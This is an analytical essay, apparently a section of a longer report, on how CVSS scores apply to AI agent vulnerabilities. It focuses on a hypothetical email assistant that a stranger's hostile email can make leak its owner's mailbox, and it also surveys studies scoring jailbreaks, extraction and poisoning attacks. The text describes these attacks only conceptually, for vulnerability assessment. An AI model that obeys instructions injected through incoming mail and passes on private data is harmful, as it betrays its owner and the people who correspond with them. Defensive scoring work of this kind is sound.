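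Some assistants ask for permission before they send anything. If the attack works only when the owner approves, the User Interaction rating in version 4.0 is Active, because FIRST lists accepting a prompt as an example of active interaction. The version 3.1 score is 6.5, the same as for the morning summary. An owner who approves dozens of requests a day may barely read them, but neither version can record how likely approval is.

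### Attack Complexity when an attack works one time in five

A language model's output is usually partly random, and it can also depend on the other mail in the inbox. So the same hostile email may work one day and fail the next. Suppose it works one time in five.

The wording of version 3.1, which the *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* reproduces, doesn't settle whether the rating should be Low or High. Low requires "repeatable success", and one success in five attempts isn't quite that. But sending five emails is hardly the "measurable amount of effort" needed for High.

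The nearest precedent is a race condition, which in version 3.1 lowered the score as much as a defence that takes real skill to get past, according to FIRST's user guide. By that precedent, the email assistant's flaw has High attack complexity and a score of 5.9.

FIRST answers this more directly in version 4.0. It says that Attack Complexity does not depend on the time or number of attempts an attacker needs, and it puts race conditions under Attack Requirements instead. An assessor who follows this would choose Low for Attack Complexity and Present for Attack Requirements.

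That works well if the failures are due to chance. But four messages in five may fail because the vendor trained the model to ignore instructions in incoming mail. Such training is a security measure, which belongs under Attack Complexity. FIRST separates the two metrics partly by what happens when an attacker does nothing about the obstacle. A security measure makes the attack fail every time, while other conditions may let it through occasionally. Training a model to resist injection is a security measure that still lets some attacks through, so it fits both descriptions.

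Address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which shuffles the locations of data in memory, is a rough equivalent in conventional software. An attacker can occasionally get past it with a lucky guess, but FIRST still lists it as a reason to rate Attack Complexity High. An assessor could defend either rating for the email assistant, depending on whether they compare the model's resistance to a race condition or to ASLR.

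A success rate per message also says little about how hard the attack is overall. If each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.8^*n*:

| Messages sent to one owner | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

The attempts won't be fully independent. A model that resists a message once may well resist a near copy, and a run of odd emails could alert the owner. But an attacker who doesn't care whose mailbox leaks can send one message each to a thousand owners and expect about 200 leaks. Even at a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. FIRST sets no success rate at which the rating should change, so in version 3.1 an assessor has to choose between the two ratings, and the choice changes the score by 1.6 points.

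Success rates also change whenever the vendor updates the model, while base metrics are supposed to stay constant over time. FIRST's user guide explicitly allows several base scores for a flaw that affects several versions of a product, so a vendor could score each version of the model separately. This is only a partial remedy, because customers can't match a score to a version if they don't know which one they are using. The public record for EchoLeak, for example, gave no version number.

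### Privileges Required

An agent often holds considerable permissions, and an assessor may be tempted to count them under Privileges Required. The assessor might reason that if the assistant works through its owner's account, the attack uses an ordinary user's privileges and the metric should be rated Low. That would reduce the score to 6.5.

FIRST's definition rules this out. Privileges Required covers only the privileges the attacker must have before the attack, and the stranger has none. The agent's permissions matter for the damage ratings, because they determine what the attacker can reach after the attack succeeds. Entering them under Privileges Required would also make the more dangerous agent appear to have the milder flaw, because an agent with administrator rights would get a rating of High and a score of 4.9.

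Many coding agents read bug reports on public websites where anyone can open a free account and post. FIRST says that accounts people can create for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement, so Privileges Required is rated None even though an attacker needs an account to post. The rating would be Low if the agent read only reports from a company's own staff.

### Scope and the subsequent system

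The email assistant's base score is 7.5 if the assistant and the mailbox are one product under one security authority. Many assistants are built differently. The assistant may be a separate service that signs in to a mail server with its own rules about who can read what. An assessor could then say that a flaw in one system has harmed another, rate Scope as Changed, and arrive at 8.6, even though the attacker obtains the same mail.

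Version 4.0 has no Scope metric, but the assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If it includes the mailbox, the leak counts as an impact on the vulnerable system. If the mail server is a subsequent system, the leak counts as an impact on that system, and the assessor must also decide whether the assistant itself lost anything. For an agent with ten tools from ten companies, the assessor has to draw this boundary for each tool.

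Developers of ordinary web software also struggle with the boundary. In a forum thread, *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a contributor to the wiki software XWiki reported having a hard time with the new ratings. The difficulty was with cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website run hostile code in a visitor's browser and one of the most familiar flaws on the web. FIRST's user guide treats the browser as the subsequent system in this case, but the contributor still couldn't see how the browser itself was harmed, since browsers keep websites strictly apart.

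### Confidentiality, Integrity and Availability

FIRST tells assessors to limit the damage they score to a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. For the leaking assistant, that outcome is disclosure of the mailbox's contents, so Confidentiality is High. Integrity is less clear, because the stranger hasn't altered any mail but has changed what the assistant does, and the owner may now be reading a summary that the stranger has influenced.

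An assessor who counts the assistant's behaviour or answers as altered data could rate Integrity Low or even High. The score would then rise from 7.5 to 8.2 or 9.1 (Critical), respectively. Microsoft and the NVD rated this metric differently for EchoLeak.

A good argument for the narrower reading is that every successful prompt injection changes what a model does. If that alone counted as a loss of integrity, no successful prompt injection could be rated None for integrity, and the metric would no longer distinguish an attack that only reads mail from one that rewrites it. But some people rely on an assistant's answers as they would on a database, and for them a false answer does much the same harm as a false record. An assessor could account for both points by treating an altered answer as a loss of integrity only when the attacker can control its content and someone is likely to act on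 it.

### Eight scores for one assistant

Three of these choices change the version 3.1 score as follows. Requiring user interaction reduces the exploitability part:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

Base score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, rounded up to 6.5

High complexity reduces it further:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221

Base score = 3.595 + 2.221 = 5.816, rounded up to 5.9

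A Changed Scope leaves the exploitability part at 3.887 but brings in the other variant of the impact formula:

Impact = 7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 = 3.993

Base score = 1.08 × (3.993 + 3.887) = 8.510, rounded up to 8.6

The choices can also occur together:

| User Interaction | Attack Complexity | Score if Scope is Unchanged | Score if Scope is Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | 7.5 | 8.6 |
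| Required | Low | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| None | High | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| Required | High | 5.3 | 6.1 |

All eight scores rate the loss of one mailbox to one email. Three are High and five are Medium, and the highest is 3.3 points above the lowest.

The formula adds very little to this uncertainty. NIST (2022) compared CVSS base scores with those of the closest scoring system that fully agrees with the expert opinion behind the formula. The scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most, while any one of the three choices above moves the email assistant's score by at least a full point.

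Some rows describe the same product better than others. The vendor can look up whether the owner must ask for a summary, but two assessors who knew everything about the assistant could still disagree about Scope and Attack Complexity.

### Fifty-six attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested how well existing systems distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks from the research literature, eight for each of seven types, and scored each one with CVSS and three other systems: DREAD, which averages five ratings out of 10, including damage and reproducibility; OWASP Risk Rating, which multiplies an estimate of likelihood by an estimate of impact; and SSVC, a decision tree that ends in a recommended action.

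Human experts would have needed a very long time to score 56 attacks under four rating systems, so the researchers used three language models instead (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI). They averaged their ratings, reviewed the models' reasoning, and then measured how much each factor varied within each type of attack. For CVSS and SSVC they used entropy, which is zero if all eight attacks of a type have the same rating and grows as the ratings spread out.

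They concluded that the scores vary very little and that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks. SSVC hardly separated the attacks, since its recommendation was "Immediate", the most urgent, for 47 of them.

The CVSS vectors they published show a more mixed picture:

| Type of attack | Different vectors among the eight | Attacks with High complexity | Published CVSS scores |
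|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, attacker can inspect the model | 4 | 5 | 6.9 to 8.5 |
| Jailbreak, attacker can only query the model | 5 | 1 | 5.4 to 8.2 |
| Prompt injection | 6 | 5 | 5.9 to 9.3 |
| Evasion (altered input that misleads the model) | 2 | 3 | 5.9 to 7.5 |
| Extraction of training data or prompts | 2 | 5 | 6.8 to 8.6 |
| Inference of what was in the training data | 2 | 2 | 6.8 to 8.6 |
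| Poisoning and backdoors | 5 | 6 | 5.3 to 9.3 |

The conclusion holds well for evasion, extraction and inference. Attacks within each of these types differ only in Attack Complexity, so each type has only two possible scores. The conclusion doesn't hold for prompt injection, where scores range from Medium to Critical.

Nearly all of these attacks come over a network, so Network is the correct rating for them, and the low variation isn't necessarily a fault. An organisation can't use Attack Vector to rank one prompt injection against another, but it can still use the metric to tell a remote attack from one that needs physical access.

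A more basic difficulty is that most of the 56 are techniques from research papers, not flaws in particular products. CVSS damage ratings depend on what the affected system holds and does. A jailbreak's effect on confidentiality can't be rated without knowing which assistant it works on, so the models had to assume a system. For example, indirect prompt injection scored 5.9, and its vector differs from the email assistant's in four of the eight metrics, with High complexity, Required user interaction, Low confidentiality damage and High integrity damage. Neither vector is clearly wrong, because the models weren't rating the email assistant's mailbox leak.

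The study's main weakness is that it used language models as assessors. Llama at first counted the attacker's own actions as user interaction, although FIRST's definition excludes them. Perplexity AI gave the same attacks different confidentiality ratings in separate conversations. When a model seemed to be mistaken, the researchers asked it leading questions until it changed its answer, so the final ratings partly reflect the researchers' views. Four of the published scores also don't match the vectors published with them. One jailbreak has a score of 5.4, but its vector gives 3.7.

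Mansour Bahar and Wazan checked their method against the NVD, using nine CVEs with identifiers from 2014 to 2019. The models' CVSS vectors matched the NVD's exactly for seven of them. This agreement may overstate the method's accuracy, because the CVEs are old enough that the models may have seen the NVD's vectors in training.

The researchers single out Attack Complexity as the CVSS metric that varied most. A count of their vectors gives 27 of the 56 attacks (48%) High complexity, compared with about 16% for ordinary software.

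### How consistently do assessors score ordinary software?

That 16% comes from Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, a study of more than 31,000 CVEs with version 3.1 vectors. The paper also reports an earlier experiment in which Wunder and colleagues had human assessors rate the same vulnerabilities twice. The second time, 68% of them changed their CVSS ratings. Differences in information or commercial interest between assessors can't explain those changes, because each person was compared with their own earlier ratings. Attack Vector and Privileges Required caused the most errors.

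Professional scorers disagree about conventional flaws too. NIST has published comparisons of its analysts' ratings with those of another scorer. In one case, the other scorer rated attack complexity Low and damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability High. NIST's analyst rated complexity High, because the attacker had to intercept traffic, and found no damage to integrity or availability. For a flaw that is otherwise as easy to exploit as the email assistant's, these changes would reduce the score from 9.8 to 5.9. In another case, CVE-2024-45744, NIST's analyst chose the lower complexity rating.

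FIRST's experts didn't fully agree when they ranked the 270 groups of vectors for CVSS 4.0. FIRST turned their comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the rating method used in chess. Where two groups ended up close together, a number of experts had disagreed with the final order. Only five members of a committee of more than 30 marked the boundaries between the severity bands, and FIRST averaged their answers.

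Jafarikhah and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could take over the work. They gave six models the plain-text description of each CVE and asked for the eight base metrics. They compared the answers with the published ratings, and with the accuracy of always choosing the commonest value. GPT-5 did best overall:

| Metric | Always choosing the commonest value | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
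| Attack Vector | 72.65% | 87.96% |
| Attack Complexity | 83.85% | 84.66% |
| Privileges Required | 49.51% | 71.61% |
| User Interaction | 63.26% | 88.95% |
| Scope | 67.84% | 76.68% |
| Confidentiality | 45.36% | 76.05% |
| Integrity | 37.30% | 78.10% |
| Availability | 39.65% | 67.95% |
| Average | 57.40% | 78.99% |

GPT-5 averaged 79% accuracy per metric, but it can't have reproduced the whole vector for more than 68% of the CVEs, which is its accuracy on Availability. If its errors on the eight metrics were independent, it would have reproduced the whole vector for about 15%. The errors probably cluster in the difficult cases, so the true figure is likely between the two.

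Some of the ratings counted as errors may be correct. The researchers treated the published ratings as correct, but the scorers who produce those disagree with each other and, if Wunder and colleagues are right, with their own earlier ratings. A model that applied FIRST's definitions perfectly would still be marked wrong wherever the published rating misapplied them.

Better models may not help much, because the six models tended to fail on the same CVEs. On Availability, all six were wrong about the same 28.7% of CVEs. Using another machine-learning model to combine their answers raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues think the CVE descriptions cause the errors, since they often leave out the privileges an attacker needs or whether a user has to act. GPT-4o gave similar reasons when asked to explain some of its mistakes, although a model's account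 of its own errors is weak evidence.

The results for Attack Complexity matter most for agents, because automated scoring looks least reliable on this metric and an agent's behaviour is hardest to classify on it. On ordinary software, GPT-5 was less than one percentage point more accurate than always answering Low, which is correct for 84% of ordinary flaws. Always answering Low would have been correct for barely half of the 56 attacks on language models.

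The study also gives some reason to doubt the check that Mansour Bahar and Wazan made. In a trial on 1,000 CVEs, Jafarikhah and colleagues added the CVE identifier to the description, and accuracy rose sharply because the models were recalling known vectors. They therefore left the identifiers out of the main experiment. Recall could also explain some of the seven matches out of nine.

### What clearer guidance could settle

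Most of the difficulties with rating agent vulnerabilities also arise with other software. Assessors already argued about files from remote attackers, where one system ends and another begins, and which privileges count. The security company Rapid7 (2023) presented the more detailed exploitability metrics in CVSS 4.0 as an answer to a frequent complaint that scores for software in general lacked granularity. The mostly new difficulty is rating an attack that succeeds only some of the time, against a defence that works only some of the time, in a product whose behaviour can change with every model update.

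A defender of CVSS could reasonably say that FIRST only needs to publish worked examples for agents. These could show that asking for a summary is Passive interaction, that an agent's own permissions count toward the damage, and where the boundary lies when an assistant signs in to someone else's mail server. Assessors might dislike some of the answers, but they would score these cases the same way.

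FIRST has settled disputes this way before. Its *User Guide* for version 3.1 added guidance for situations people had considered ambiguous, for example by widening the Adjacent rating to include restricted networks such as VPNs.

Vendors could also remove some of the disagreement by publishing more facts. The CVE Program recommends that CVE records include the relevant configurations, authentication requirements and deployment dependencies. For an email assistant, the vendor could state whether the assistant reads mail unprompted and whether the mailbox belongs to a separate service. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong link between a description's length and the accuracy of the models' ratings, which suggests that a few specific facts matter more than length.

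Guidance has limits, as the XWiki contributor's trouble with cross-site scripting shows. It also can't add distinctions that a metric lacks. If FIRST ruled that an attack which can fail by chance always has Attack Requirements, assessors would agree on the rating, but an attack that works nine times in ten would get the same rating as one that works once in a thousand.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan suggest adding success rates as a factor, though they admit that these are hard to measure. A vendor could try this without waiting for a new version of CVSS, because FIRST's user guide describes how industries can add their own metrics beside the official ones. The vendor could publish a success rate next to the usual vector, but it would need to state the number of attempts, the model version and the defences that were switched on. Customers could learn very little from a rate measured on a model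 the vendor no longer uses.

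## Can CVSS reflect the victim's role, data access and organisation?

CVSS can account for much of what a base score leaves out through its environmental metrics, which each organisation sets for itself. EchoLeak's 9.3 is a base score, so it doesn't reflect whether the victim is a trainee or a chief lawyer. FIRST expects each organisation to complete the score by adding its own environmental metrics.

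### Security requirements

The organisation sets a security requirement for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A requirement is Low if a loss would have only a limited adverse effect on the organisation or people associated with it, such as employees and customers. It is Medium if the effect would be serious, and High if it would be catastrophic. FIRST's user guide bases the confidentiality requirement on the classification of the data that a system's user or applications store or use. This suits an email assistant well, because its owners differ in how sensitive their mail is.

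In version 3.1, the formula multiplies each damage rating by 0.5, 1 or 1.5, depending on the requirement. For the leaking email assistant, the exploitability part stays at 3.887 and only the impact part changes:

| Confidentiality requirement | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low (the trainee's lunch arrangements) | 6.42 × 0.5 × 0.56 = 1.798 | 5.7 |
| Medium (an ordinary employee's mail) | 6.42 × 1 × 0.56 = 3.595 | 7.5 |
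| High (the lawyer's merger terms) | 6.42 × 1.5 × 0.56 = 5.393 | 9.3 |

The same flaw is now Medium for the trainee and Critical for the lawyer. The integrity and availability requirements make no difference, because the attack damages neither. The two scores differ by 3.6 points, slightly more than the 3.3 points between the highest and lowest of the eight base scores that different assessors could defend for this assistant.

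But adjusting a score doesn't settle those earlier disagreements. If the organisation starts from Microsoft's vector for EchoLeak and leaves out the temporal metrics, the trainee's score is 7.6 and the lawyer's is 10.0. If it starts from the NVD's vector, the scores are 5.7 and 9.3. The trainee's score under Microsoft's ratings is slightly higher than an ordinary employee's under the NVD's.

### Overriding the base ratings

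The other environmental metrics, called modified base metrics, let an organisation override the vendor's ratings. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator rights by default, so a compromise has a High impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. An organisation that runs the service with reduced privileges can rate all three impacts as Low. Restricting an AI agent's permissions is closely comparable to reducing the service's privileges.

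Each row below changes one thing about the email assistant and keeps the confidentiality requirement at Medium:

| Deployment | Modified rating | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
| As the vendor assumed | None | 7.5 |
| The owner must approve each outgoing message | User Interaction: Required | 6.5 |
| The assistant can read only a folder of routine mail | Confidentiality: Low | 5.3 |
| The assistant has no way to send anything to an outsider | Confidentiality: None | 0.0 |
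| The attack can also make the assistant alter important records | Integrity: High | 9.1 |

The 0.0 arises because the formula returns zero whenever an attack does no damage. The adjustments also combine with the requirements. With mandatory approval, the trainee's score is 4.7 and the lawyer's is 8.3.

Context can change a CVSS score substantially. FIRST's implementation guide, published in January 2026, gives a version 4.0 example in which an attacker can take complete control of a network device. A firewall, an intrusion prevention system and other controls reduce the score from 9.3 to 1.0, and the absence of any reported exploit reduces it further to 0.1.

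Many of the controls in that example protect a machine from people who shouldn't reach it, so they do less for an assistant that is meant to accept email from strangers. A firewall that lets email through doesn't justify changing Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent.

Encryption could lead to a worse mistake. The guide suggests that an organisation which encrypts all its workstations and servers can lower the confidentiality rating in bulk, to Low or even None. This is reasonable if the attacker steals a disk, but the email assistant has to read decrypted mail, and a hostile message makes it pass on what it has read. Setting Confidentiality to None in bulk would give the leaking assistant a score of 0.0 even though the attack still worked. FIRST tells analysts to validate controls beforehand and to understand where they sit on the attack path, so this would be a misuse of the guide, but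 it would be an easy mistake to make.

### The same adjustments in version 4.0

Version 4.0 treats an unspecified requirement as High, so confirming that the lawyer's mailbox is highly confidential does not change its score. Only the trainee's and the ordinary employee's scores fall. A published version 4.0 base score is therefore effectively the score for the chief lawyer's mailbox, whoever the owner is.

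Medium and Low also give closer scores than in version 3.1. Both move the email assistant from the group for a High loss that meets a High requirement to the same milder group, where Low scores slightly lower than Medium.

A more serious difficulty is that, in FIRST's specification, the requirements combine only with damage to the vulnerable system, not with damage to subsequent systems. Intigriti's *Adoption of CVSS v4 vulnerability assessment calculator* repeats FIRST's description of the metric as the confidentiality requirement "of the vulnerable system". If an assessor treats the mail server as a separate system and records the leak only there, setting the confidentiality requirement to Low for the trainee won't change the score.

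Version 3.1 doesn't have this gap, because its requirements multiply whatever damage the assessor recorded. In version 4.0, the organisation can get around it by lowering the confidentiality rating for the subsequent system, but only if an analyst notices that the ordinary method has failed. A tool that fills in requirements automatically would return the same score for everyone.

### What the supplemental metrics record

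For the email assistant, a vendor could plausibly rate the six supplemental metrics, which leave the score unchanged, as follows:

| Metric | Question | Plausible rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could exploitation injure someone seriously? | Negligible |
| Automatable | Can an attacker automate the attack across many targets? | Yes |
| Recovery | Does the service recover by itself? | Automatic |
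| Value Density | How much does one success give the attacker? | Diffuse |
| Vulnerability Response Effort | How hard is the first response? | Low, if a setting turns off automatic reading |
| Provider Urgency | How urgent does the vendor consider it? | The vendor's own judgement |

The Automatable metric matters a great deal for prompt injection because no base metric measures how many people one attacker can reach. FIRST treats a vulnerability as automatable only if the attacker can "reliably" automate every step from finding targets to exploitation. An attack that works one time in five isn't reliable against a particular owner, but an attacker who tries it on many owners can rely on it working against some of them.

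Recovery is less helpful because FIRST defines it by whether services come back after an attack. If an assistant leaks the merger terms to a stranger but never stops working, the rating is Automatic, even though the leak can't be undone.

Safety is a supplemental metric in CVSS, which doesn't affect the score, but an organisation can also enter it as a value in the environmental metrics, which does. There it is the most severe level of harm to subsequent systems, a level the base metrics don't include. A hospital, for instance, would use it if an agent could change medication instructions. FIRST allows this value only for integrity and availability, so if the assistant leaked the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the organisation could not rate the confidentiality impact as Safety.

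The implementation guide recommends a separate process for flaws that threaten safety, cause permanent damage or expose especially valuable information. An organisation could follow that advice for AI assistants without agreeing on a new formula. But the vendor supplies one set of ratings for all its customers, even though an assistant's Value Density may be Diffuse where it reads one person's mail and Concentrated where a customer has connected it to everyone's mail.

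### One assistant, many users

CVSS has a metric for the privileges an attacker needs, but none for the victim's role. An assessor has to translate the role into the sensitivity of the data and the damage the assistant could do. Access to sensitive data doesn't always mean the assistant could do much damage. The chief lawyer's mailbox contains a lot of confidential information, but her assistant may be unable to change anything important. A finance director's assistant may be able to submit payments as well as read sensitive data.

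If the attack could make the finance director's assistant submit a false payment, the organisation could set both the confidentiality requirement and the integrity rating to High, and the version 3.1 score would be 9.8. The organisation would need some reason to think the attack could do this, since the published flaw only leaks mail. CVSS can therefore produce a sensible score for any of the three people, but its metrics describe "the affected IT asset", and a hosted assistant will often be a single entry in the company's asset list.

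FIRST's user guide describes how to automate environmental scoring for 100 servers. A scanner reports each server's name and flaws, an asset database records its security requirements and whether it faces the internet, and software combines the two. A company could do much the same for assistants, with a list of users or user groups in place of the servers. The standard doesn't prevent this, and FIRST acknowledges that the same software can have very different contexts within one organisation. It leaves the organisation to decide how finely to distinguish them.

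If the company used a single score for everyone, it would either treat a thousand unimportant mailboxes as an emergency (at 9.3) or overlook the few that an attacker would choose (at 5.7). An average across all users would understate the danger from an attacker who has done some research, because knowing the lawyer's email address is enough to target her.

Two groups of employees may be enough. The implementation guide suggests identifying the systems that matter most to the business and giving the rest lower requirements. A company could do the same with people, putting executives, lawyers and finance staff in one group and everyone else in another. It would get most of the benefit of the calculation above without assessing each employee.

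Job titles are only a rough guide to access. A trainee may still have permission to read a shared mailbox that should have been closed, or may have received the merger terms in a forwarded message. The company needs a reliable record of what each group's assistants can read. Without one, the separate scores will look more precise than they are.

With hosted assistants, separate scores can help a company decide whose assistant to switch off until the vendor fixes the flaw, and whose mail to examine first for signs of a leak. They don't help it decide whose software to patch first, because the vendor usually installs the fix for everyone at once.

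### New connectors

An agent's access can change much faster than a server's. A connector gives an agent access to another service, such as a shared drive or a calendar. If the trainee's assistant is connected to a drive that holds confidential contracts, the confidentiality requirement changes from Low to High and the version 3.1 score rises from 5.7 to 9.3. The flaw has not changed, so the vendor has no reason to publish anything.

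A connector can also undo a control. Suppose the company has blocked every way for the assistant to send information outside and correctly lowered the score to 0.0. Someone then adds a tool that can request any web page. If the attacker can make the assistant include private text in such a request, information can leave again, and the score returns to 7.5 for a user with a Medium requirement.

FIRST's guide says that a typical configuration database is far from complete, but that some data is always better than none. That seems fair for a record of which servers are behind a firewall. It is more doubtful for an agent whose users can add tools themselves, because an outdated record is most likely to miss recently added access, which would make the score too low.

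A company can reduce the problem by rescoring open flaws whenever an administrator approves a connector. It could also score a few standard configurations and forbid others. Scoring every possible configuration would quickly become impractical, because five optional connectors allow 2^5, or 32, combinations, and two user groups double that to 64 scores for each flaw. Software can calculate the scores, but someone has to determine what each connector exposes.

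### What a customer can see of a hosted assistant

To override an exploitability rating, a customer needs to know how the attack works. For example, requiring approval for outgoing messages lowers the score only if the text can't leave the company some other way. Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak doesn't give a customer enough information to decide whether that is the case.

Customers can usually judge how important their own data is, so they can set the security requirements even when the vendor publishes very little. They are much less able to set the modified base metrics, which depend on the details the vendor left out. Scoring groups of users separately doesn't help, because every group's score would depend on the same missing details.

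FIRST explains that vendors leave out context because they may not know how customers deploy their products. The vendor of a hosted assistant may know much of this context, because its own systems have to store which connectors a customer has enabled and what each assistant may access. Those systems don't show how much harm a leak would do to the customer, so the vendor could calculate part of the environmental score and leave the customer to enter the security requirements. The result would probably be more accurate than a guess based on a short advisory, as long as customers could inspect the vendor's assumptions.

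### Scores that are already near 10

Most of the coding agent flaws described earlier involve High damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. With Network access, Low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction and Unchanged Scope, such a flaw has a version 3.1 score of 9.8. Changing all three security requirements together has this effect:

| All three requirements | Email assistant that leaks its mailbox | Coding agent flaw with complete compromise |
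|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| Medium | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| High | 9.3 | 9.8 |

The last column stops rising because the formula caps the combined damage at 0.915, and three High ratings reach 0.9148. A developer's test machine and a server that builds software for millions of customers could both score 9.8. If the organisation changes only the requirements, even a machine whose loss would hardly matter scores 8.0.

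Overriding the damage ratings lets the organisation lower the score further. If the agent works in a disposable container with little of value inside, the organisation might set all three ratings to Low, which gives a score of 7.3. But it can't raise the build server's score. Separate scores therefore help when an organisation can show that some deployments are less dangerous, but they can't rank the most dangerous ones against each other.

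*The CVSS Deception*, a talk by Islam and Sand at the 2024 Black Hat Europe security conference, argues that the CVSS formula underrates flaws that do severe damage of only one kind. Their example is CVE-2020-8187, a flaw in Citrix's network equipment that attackers could use to disrupt remote work during the COVID-19 pandemic. They advise organisations to look for vectors that, like the leaking email assistant's, have one High damage rating and two Nones, especially on public-facing systems that support critical services.

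The security requirements already address part of this criticism. An easy remote attack that only stops a service from working scores 7.5 with Unchanged Scope, and a High availability requirement raises it to 9.3. Islam and Sand say that CVSS gives equal weight to the three kinds of damage and overlooks an organisation's priorities, which is true of the version 3.1 base score but not of the environmental score. Their advice is still useful to an organisation that uses only the base score.

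### How often do organisations adjust the scores?

In 2023, Tenable's *CVSSv4 is Coming* reported that organisations rarely apply the additional metrics. FIRST's guide says that adding environmental metrics by themselves is "rare" and that extended scores have "often overlooked value". Neither source gives a figure, and Tenable sells vulnerability management products. But FIRST has good reason to want people to use the metrics, so its admission has some credibility.

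The NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says that the NVD assesses only base metrics and provides a calculator for users who want to add the other metrics.

FIRST's guide recommends adding threat information before environmental data, because much of the threat information is free to download, while an organisation has to supply the environmental data itself. This takes work, since the organisation has to build an inventory of its systems and keep it accurate. It may also need to document each change for auditors and get a manager's approval. The guide therefore suggests starting with the data that is easiest to find and adding detail only if it would change decisions.

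Islam and Sand, who work in vulnerability management and security architecture, estimate that about 11% of vulnerabilities depend on conditions in the user's environment. For example, Citrix's equipment was exploitable through CVE-2023-4966 only if the customer had configured it for certain roles. They suggest finding such cases by searching vulnerability descriptions for words like "when", "should" and "configured". That would be a crude filter for AI assistants, since the short descriptions of the Copilot leaks mention no conditions.

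Some sectors and platforms have made the metrics easier to use. MITRE's *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (2021) has a section on each of the three security requirements, followed by one on the challenges of modified base metrics. The bug bounty platform HackerOne builds the requirements into its own calculation, according to its *CVSS 3.0* page. It applies the usual multipliers of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and adds a fourth option, None, which removes that kind of damage from the score. A researcher can therefore receive a different score on HackerOne than from FIRST's calculator. HackerOne shows that a platform can use the requirements routinely, but outsiders may not recognise the resulting scores.

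Even the official formulas can be confusing, because a vector's base and environmental scores can differ when nobody has adjusted anything. Islam and Sand found a version 3.1 vector with a base score of 9.0 and an environmental score of 9.1. The difference arises because the specification uses slightly different equations for the two scores when Scope is Changed, though they call it a rounding error. Similarly, the flaw in Semantic Kernel has a base score of 9.9, but the environmental equation gives 9.98, which rounds up to 10.0. This explains the 10 in its CVE record better than a rounding mistake does.

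Islam and Sand propose four additional metrics, covering known use by advanced attackers, dependencies on the environment, harm to privacy, and harm to critical business services. The second and fourth overlap with the environmental metrics that organisations already neglect, so adding them under new names may not change much. The case for a separate privacy metric is stronger. Islam and Sand cite CVE-2019-13450, which was rated only Medium even though it let a website force a Zoom user into a video call with the camera on. A leaked mailbox likewise exposes everyone who has written to its owner. Many of these people may be neither employees nor customers, and an organisation that considers only its own losses could easily overlook them when it sets the confidentiality requirement.

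Anyone could try out such additions as an extension to CVSS. An extension may adjust the score within the range from 0 to 10, provided it leaves the official metrics and formulas unchanged and puts its own ratings in a separate vector. FIRST mentions an earlier proposal for a privacy extension. An extension for agents could record the victim's role and the connected tools, though organisations would still have to collect this information.

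### The authority an attacker gains

Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust argued in SC Media in 2026 that vulnerability records should state what authority an attacker needs before an attack and what authority they hold afterwards. He calls these the entry state and the exit state, and has proposed them to NIST as structured fields that software can read. He thinks CVSS captures much of the entry state well through Privileges Required, but not the exit state. A Changed Scope shows that an attack crossed a boundary, but not which one or what the attacker can do on the other side.

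Greene's main example is CVE-2026-76460, a flaw in a Cisco product that controls access to networks. It can let an attacker run commands as root, the account with complete control of the system. He complains that this fact appears only in a note about signs of compromise, where automated tools are unlikely to find it.

He also points to two Cisco flaws from 2023 that attackers used together. CVE-2023-20198 gave an outsider a highly privileged account. CVE-2023-20273 required such an account and turned it into root access. The second flaw scored only 7.2, which was correct in isolation but didn't reflect its role in completing the takeover.

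CVSS partly addresses this, because FIRST's user guide allows an assessor to score a chain of flaws by combining the easiest conditions for exploitation with the worst damage. In version 3.1, complete compromise by a remote attacker scores 7.2 if the attacker needs administrator rights and 9.8 if they need no privileges. But somebody has to recognise the chain and publish the combined score. For an agent, the second link may be a permission that someone granted months ago rather than a flaw, so it has no CVE and no score.

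A base score can also leave out what an attacker does next with stolen information. In FIRST's example, a web server reveals the administrator's password, and the score reflects only a loss of confidentiality unless the assessor knows that the attacker has somewhere to log in. A mailbox often contains password-reset messages for other services. Under the same rule, the email assistant's base score wouldn't reflect access to those services, even though that may be the attacker's real aim.

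Greene's proposal would help with both problems, but it fits some agent flaws better than others. It suits an attack on a coding agent, where the exit state might be the developer's account on a particular machine. It fits the mailbox leak less well, because the stranger ends up with a copy of the mail but no account. Greene claims that a flaw with a score of 10 is "operationally ineffective" if it doesn't land on a privilege boundary. Taken literally, that would make a leak of the merger terms ineffective too. To cover such leaks, the field would have to include authority that the attacker borrows through the assistant, even for one reply.

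He also wants the record to include what the new authority governs, whether one host or every system that trusts it. A vendor can't know this for each customer. BeyondTrust sells privilege-management software, so it has a commercial interest in shifting attention to privileges, but the first two fields would help any supplier's customers. For the email assistant, the entry field could record that the attacker must be able to email the owner, and the exit field could record that the attacker can read whatever the assistant may read on the owner's behalf. The company could then look up those permissions for the trainee and the lawyer, and set the requirements and damage ratings for each.

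## How do vendors and bug bounty programmes rate AI vulnerability reports?

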